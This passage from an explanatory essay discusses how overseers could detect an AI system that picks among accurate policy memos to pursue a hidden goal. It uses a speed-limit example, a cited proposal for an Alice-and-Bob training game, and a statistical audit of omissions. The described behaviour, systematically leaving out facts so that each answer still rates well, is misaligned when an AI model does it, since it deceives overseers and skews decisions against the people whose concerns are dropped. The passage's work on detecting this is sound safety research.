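An overseer could also ask for several lists, each from a different starting point, and check whether she reaches the same verdict from each. If Ana approves the limit on every list, the differences between the lists don't affect her verdict. If her verdict varies, she can look for the facts that change it. Here those are the injuries, the shift workers and the walks to school, and she can ask for better evidence about them.

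She shouldn't just follow the majority of the lists. The charity could produce ten versions of its own list and outvote the union, and copies of one AI model may all overlook the same thing. It would help to have people with different interests write at least some of the lists, or to tell each copy to start from a particular group's concerns. Somebody would still have to choose the groups.

### Penalising hidden patterns

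A more serious risk is that a capable AI system chooses among honest lists of subclaims to pursue a goal of its own. *Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. When a task has many acceptable answers, a system can pick the ones that serve a hidden purpose and still get a good rating for each. In the paper's example, an AI research adviser always gives sound advice but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Similarly, a system that favours lower speed limits could write hundreds of accurate memos that all omit the costs to poorer drivers.

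They propose training the system in a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Applied to the memo, it would work like this:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test for a harmful feature, such as "the list omits costs to poorer drivers".
2. Alice writes a list without knowing which test he chose.
3. If her list passes the test, she wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can write a list that passes and would get a similar rating from the overseer.

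Alice can't favour one kind of omission for long, because Bob will learn to test for it. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among all the lists that would get a high rating. If every biased list has an equally good counterpart without the bias, at least half of her lists will then be unbiased.

Half is a weak guarantee, and Hilton and colleagues say they don't know how well the game would work with realistic limits on computing power. A critic in the online discussion objected that Bob could also choose reversed tests, which good answers fail. Alice would then have a reason to give bad answers about half the time, even if she would otherwise give good ones. The researchers replied that reversed tests should matter less in practice, partly because an answer that fails many tests for harm would usually look bad to the overseer.

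Random choice also helps a developer with thousands of memos more than a council with one. It prevents the system from steering every city in the same direction, but a given city may still receive a list that leaves out its shift workers. And if overseers give higher ratings to short lists that omit awkward downsides, Alice will choose only among such lists.

A developer could look for such patterns more directly by comparing memos. Suppose auditors find 20 memos in which the system left out one important fact, and all 20 facts are costs of a lower limit. If the system omitted costs and benefits equally often and independently, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The auditors could have strong evidence of bias even if each omission looked like a reasonable way to keep the memo short on its own. They would first need to know what was missing from each memo, so they would have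 to consult people such as the shift workers before counting.
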